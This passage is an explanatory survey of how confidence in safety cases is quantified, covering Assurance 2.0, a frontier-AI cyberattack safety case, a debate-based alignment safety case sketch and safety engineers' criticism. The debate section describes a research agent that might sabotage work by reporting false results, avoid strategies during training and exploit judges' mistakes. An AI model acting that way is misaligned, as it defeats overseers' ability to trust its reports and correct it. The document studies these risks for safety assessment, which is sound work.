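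These calculations treat test results as independent given the failure rate. An assessor may learn much less from a thousand patients at one hospital during one flu season than from a thousand at different places and times. A system with a high failure rate can still produce a long record without failures if its failures come in clusters. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative method to assessors who doubt independence, and finds that assuming it can make assessments extremely optimistic.

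### Combining twenty claims

A full safety case contains many claims, and the top claim often needs all of them to be true. If there are twenty, each with 99% confidence, and they are independent, the confidence in the whole set is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Under the formula for doubt, an assessor who has no further information must allow for an expected failure rate of at least 18%. Each claim would need about 99.74% confidence to raise the combined confidence to 95%.

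Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, includes this product rule and a more cautious one that adds up the doubts. Twenty doubts of 1% add up to 20%, so the combined confidence is at least 80%. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but only the product rule needs it. Subtracting the total doubt from 100% gives a valid lower limit on confidence however the claims are related. If all twenty claims are either true together or false together, for instance because they rely on the same data, the combined confidence can be as high as 99%.

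Several lines of evidence for a single claim can raise confidence in it if they are different enough. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of a claim after one test, and a true claim would pass a second test 95% of the time. If the second test repeats the first on similar patients, a false claim might also pass 90% of the time, so a pass raises confidence only to 90.5%. If the second test is run at a very different hospital, a false claim might pass only 20% of the time, and a pass raises confidence to 97.7%.

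### Putting numbers on a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to detect the attack, five more to revise the safety case, and one more to shut the model down. Including side-claims, the argument had seven components, to which the researchers assigned illustrative confidence levels between 60% and 90%. The product rule gave about 17% confidence in the whole claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero. Reaching 95% would have required about 99.3% confidence in every component, and the claim was only a small part of the full safety case.

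They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future attacks and how people will behave in an emergency. An emergency procedure that worked in a drill may fail under pressure. The developer may also rely on monitoring to catch attacks that nobody has foreseen, and would then have to estimate the chance that the monitoring misses them.

Under the rules for combining confidence, adding a claim can only lower the result, so a thorough case that spells out its assumptions scores worse than a careless one that omits them. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the numbers by hand to compensate, which makes the result more subjective. Its creators, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, advise using the figures mainly to compare versions of an argument. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of numerical confidence and one had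 a positive view.

Barrett and colleagues still found the exercise useful because it shows which doubts matter most. In their example, refuting one doubt about detection would raise confidence in the whole claim from 17% to 25%, while refuting another about the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. They also propose using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the confidence levels. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the assessor then also has to establish how well calibrated the models are.

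### An argument from a low error rate

The UK AI Security Institute has examined how a safety case might rest on an error rate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debates in which one AI system argues for an answer, another challenges it, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The agent then works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends out a research paper, which further debates check before anyone uses it. The argument has four main claims:

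1. Training has taught the agent to debate almost as well as possible.
2. An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. With an error rate of at most ε, the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every error is a deliberate step towards sabotage, because nobody can tell which errors the judges will miss. They argue that sabotage takes at least Z such steps. If a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, we should expect about ten bad actions, so Z has to be well above ten. The limit also has to hold within each run, since an average of 0.1% over 100 runs would allow 1,000 bad actions in a single run. Buhl and colleagues try to prevent bad actions from building up in this way by retraining the agent throughout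 and resetting the data centre after each run.

Buhl and colleagues stress that their argument works only in a low-stakes setting. If one bad action can cause a disaster, Z is 1 and the fourth claim fails. The third claim fails too, because retraining after the disaster comes too late. The medical assistant is in this position whenever its advice goes straight to a patient, because a single false reassurance can be fatal. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking proposed actions before the system carries them out, and hope that the most severe errors will be rarer than mild ones, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

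Even in low-stakes settings, they do not think current techniques can support a strong safety case. A model might avoid some successful strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them, and there is no reliable way to rule this out. The judges may also make systematic mistakes, which the agent would learn to exploit. The measured error rate would then be too low, however many debates the developer ran.

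### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the engineering practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, change the design to reduce the risks, and record why the remaining risk is acceptable. Safety cases for frontier AI have concentrated on tests shortly before release. But an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence.

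They also find faults in particular cases. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Barrett and colleagues later expanded this claim. More generally, Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that justifies a decision already made.

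For the medical assistant, their approach would rely less on the confidence score. An early study of hazards might identify chest pain as a symptom for which false reassurance is especially dangerous. The developer could then send every patient with chest pain to a doctor, whatever the score, and for those patients the safety case would no longer depend on the assistant's confidence.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that several of the papers they criticise already mention the whole life of a system, though briefly. The debate-based sketch uses evidence from training and continued retraining as well as from tests. Lee and colleagues argue that established practice cannot simply carry over to AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and often have no agreed right answers to test it against. Lee and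 colleagues therefore propose safety cases that developers update continually as they learn more. Their proposal uses different kinds of evidence from traditional practice, but it is consistent with Feakins and colleagues' view that a case should not end at release.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

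### What standards and companies ask for

Established standards often specify a failure rate without specifying how sure the assessor must be of it. Bishop and colleagues found no guidance on this in the then-current version of the electronics standard IEC 61508. British nuclear principles from 2006 come closer to giving guidance, since they require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software and an independent assessment of the testing. A 2007 British defence standard discusses high, medium and low confidence without assigning them numbers.

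In some industries, standards also specify how much checking each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues cite ISO 26262 for vehicle electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software. They wrote in 2025 that frontier AI had no equivalent, so developers had to decide for themselves when they had done enough. According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind had by then committed to producing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents.

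The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). A risk model traces the steps from a hazard to the harm it causes and estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because a safety case starts from a claim to defend and need not cover every route to harm. They want developers to build the models, independent experts to audit them, and regulators to compare the results with limits set in advance.

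Touzet and colleagues also compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine estimates of probability with fixed requirements for the worst events. For the medical assistant, a 0.1% limit on false reassurance is a probabilistic requirement, and a rule that a doctor sees every patient with chest pain is a fixed one. A program can enforce the fixed rule reliably if patients tick a box for chest pain. If the assistant has to recognise chest pain from a free-text description, the rule depends on a model that can be confidently wrong. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe, so that fixed requirements can also apply inside the model.
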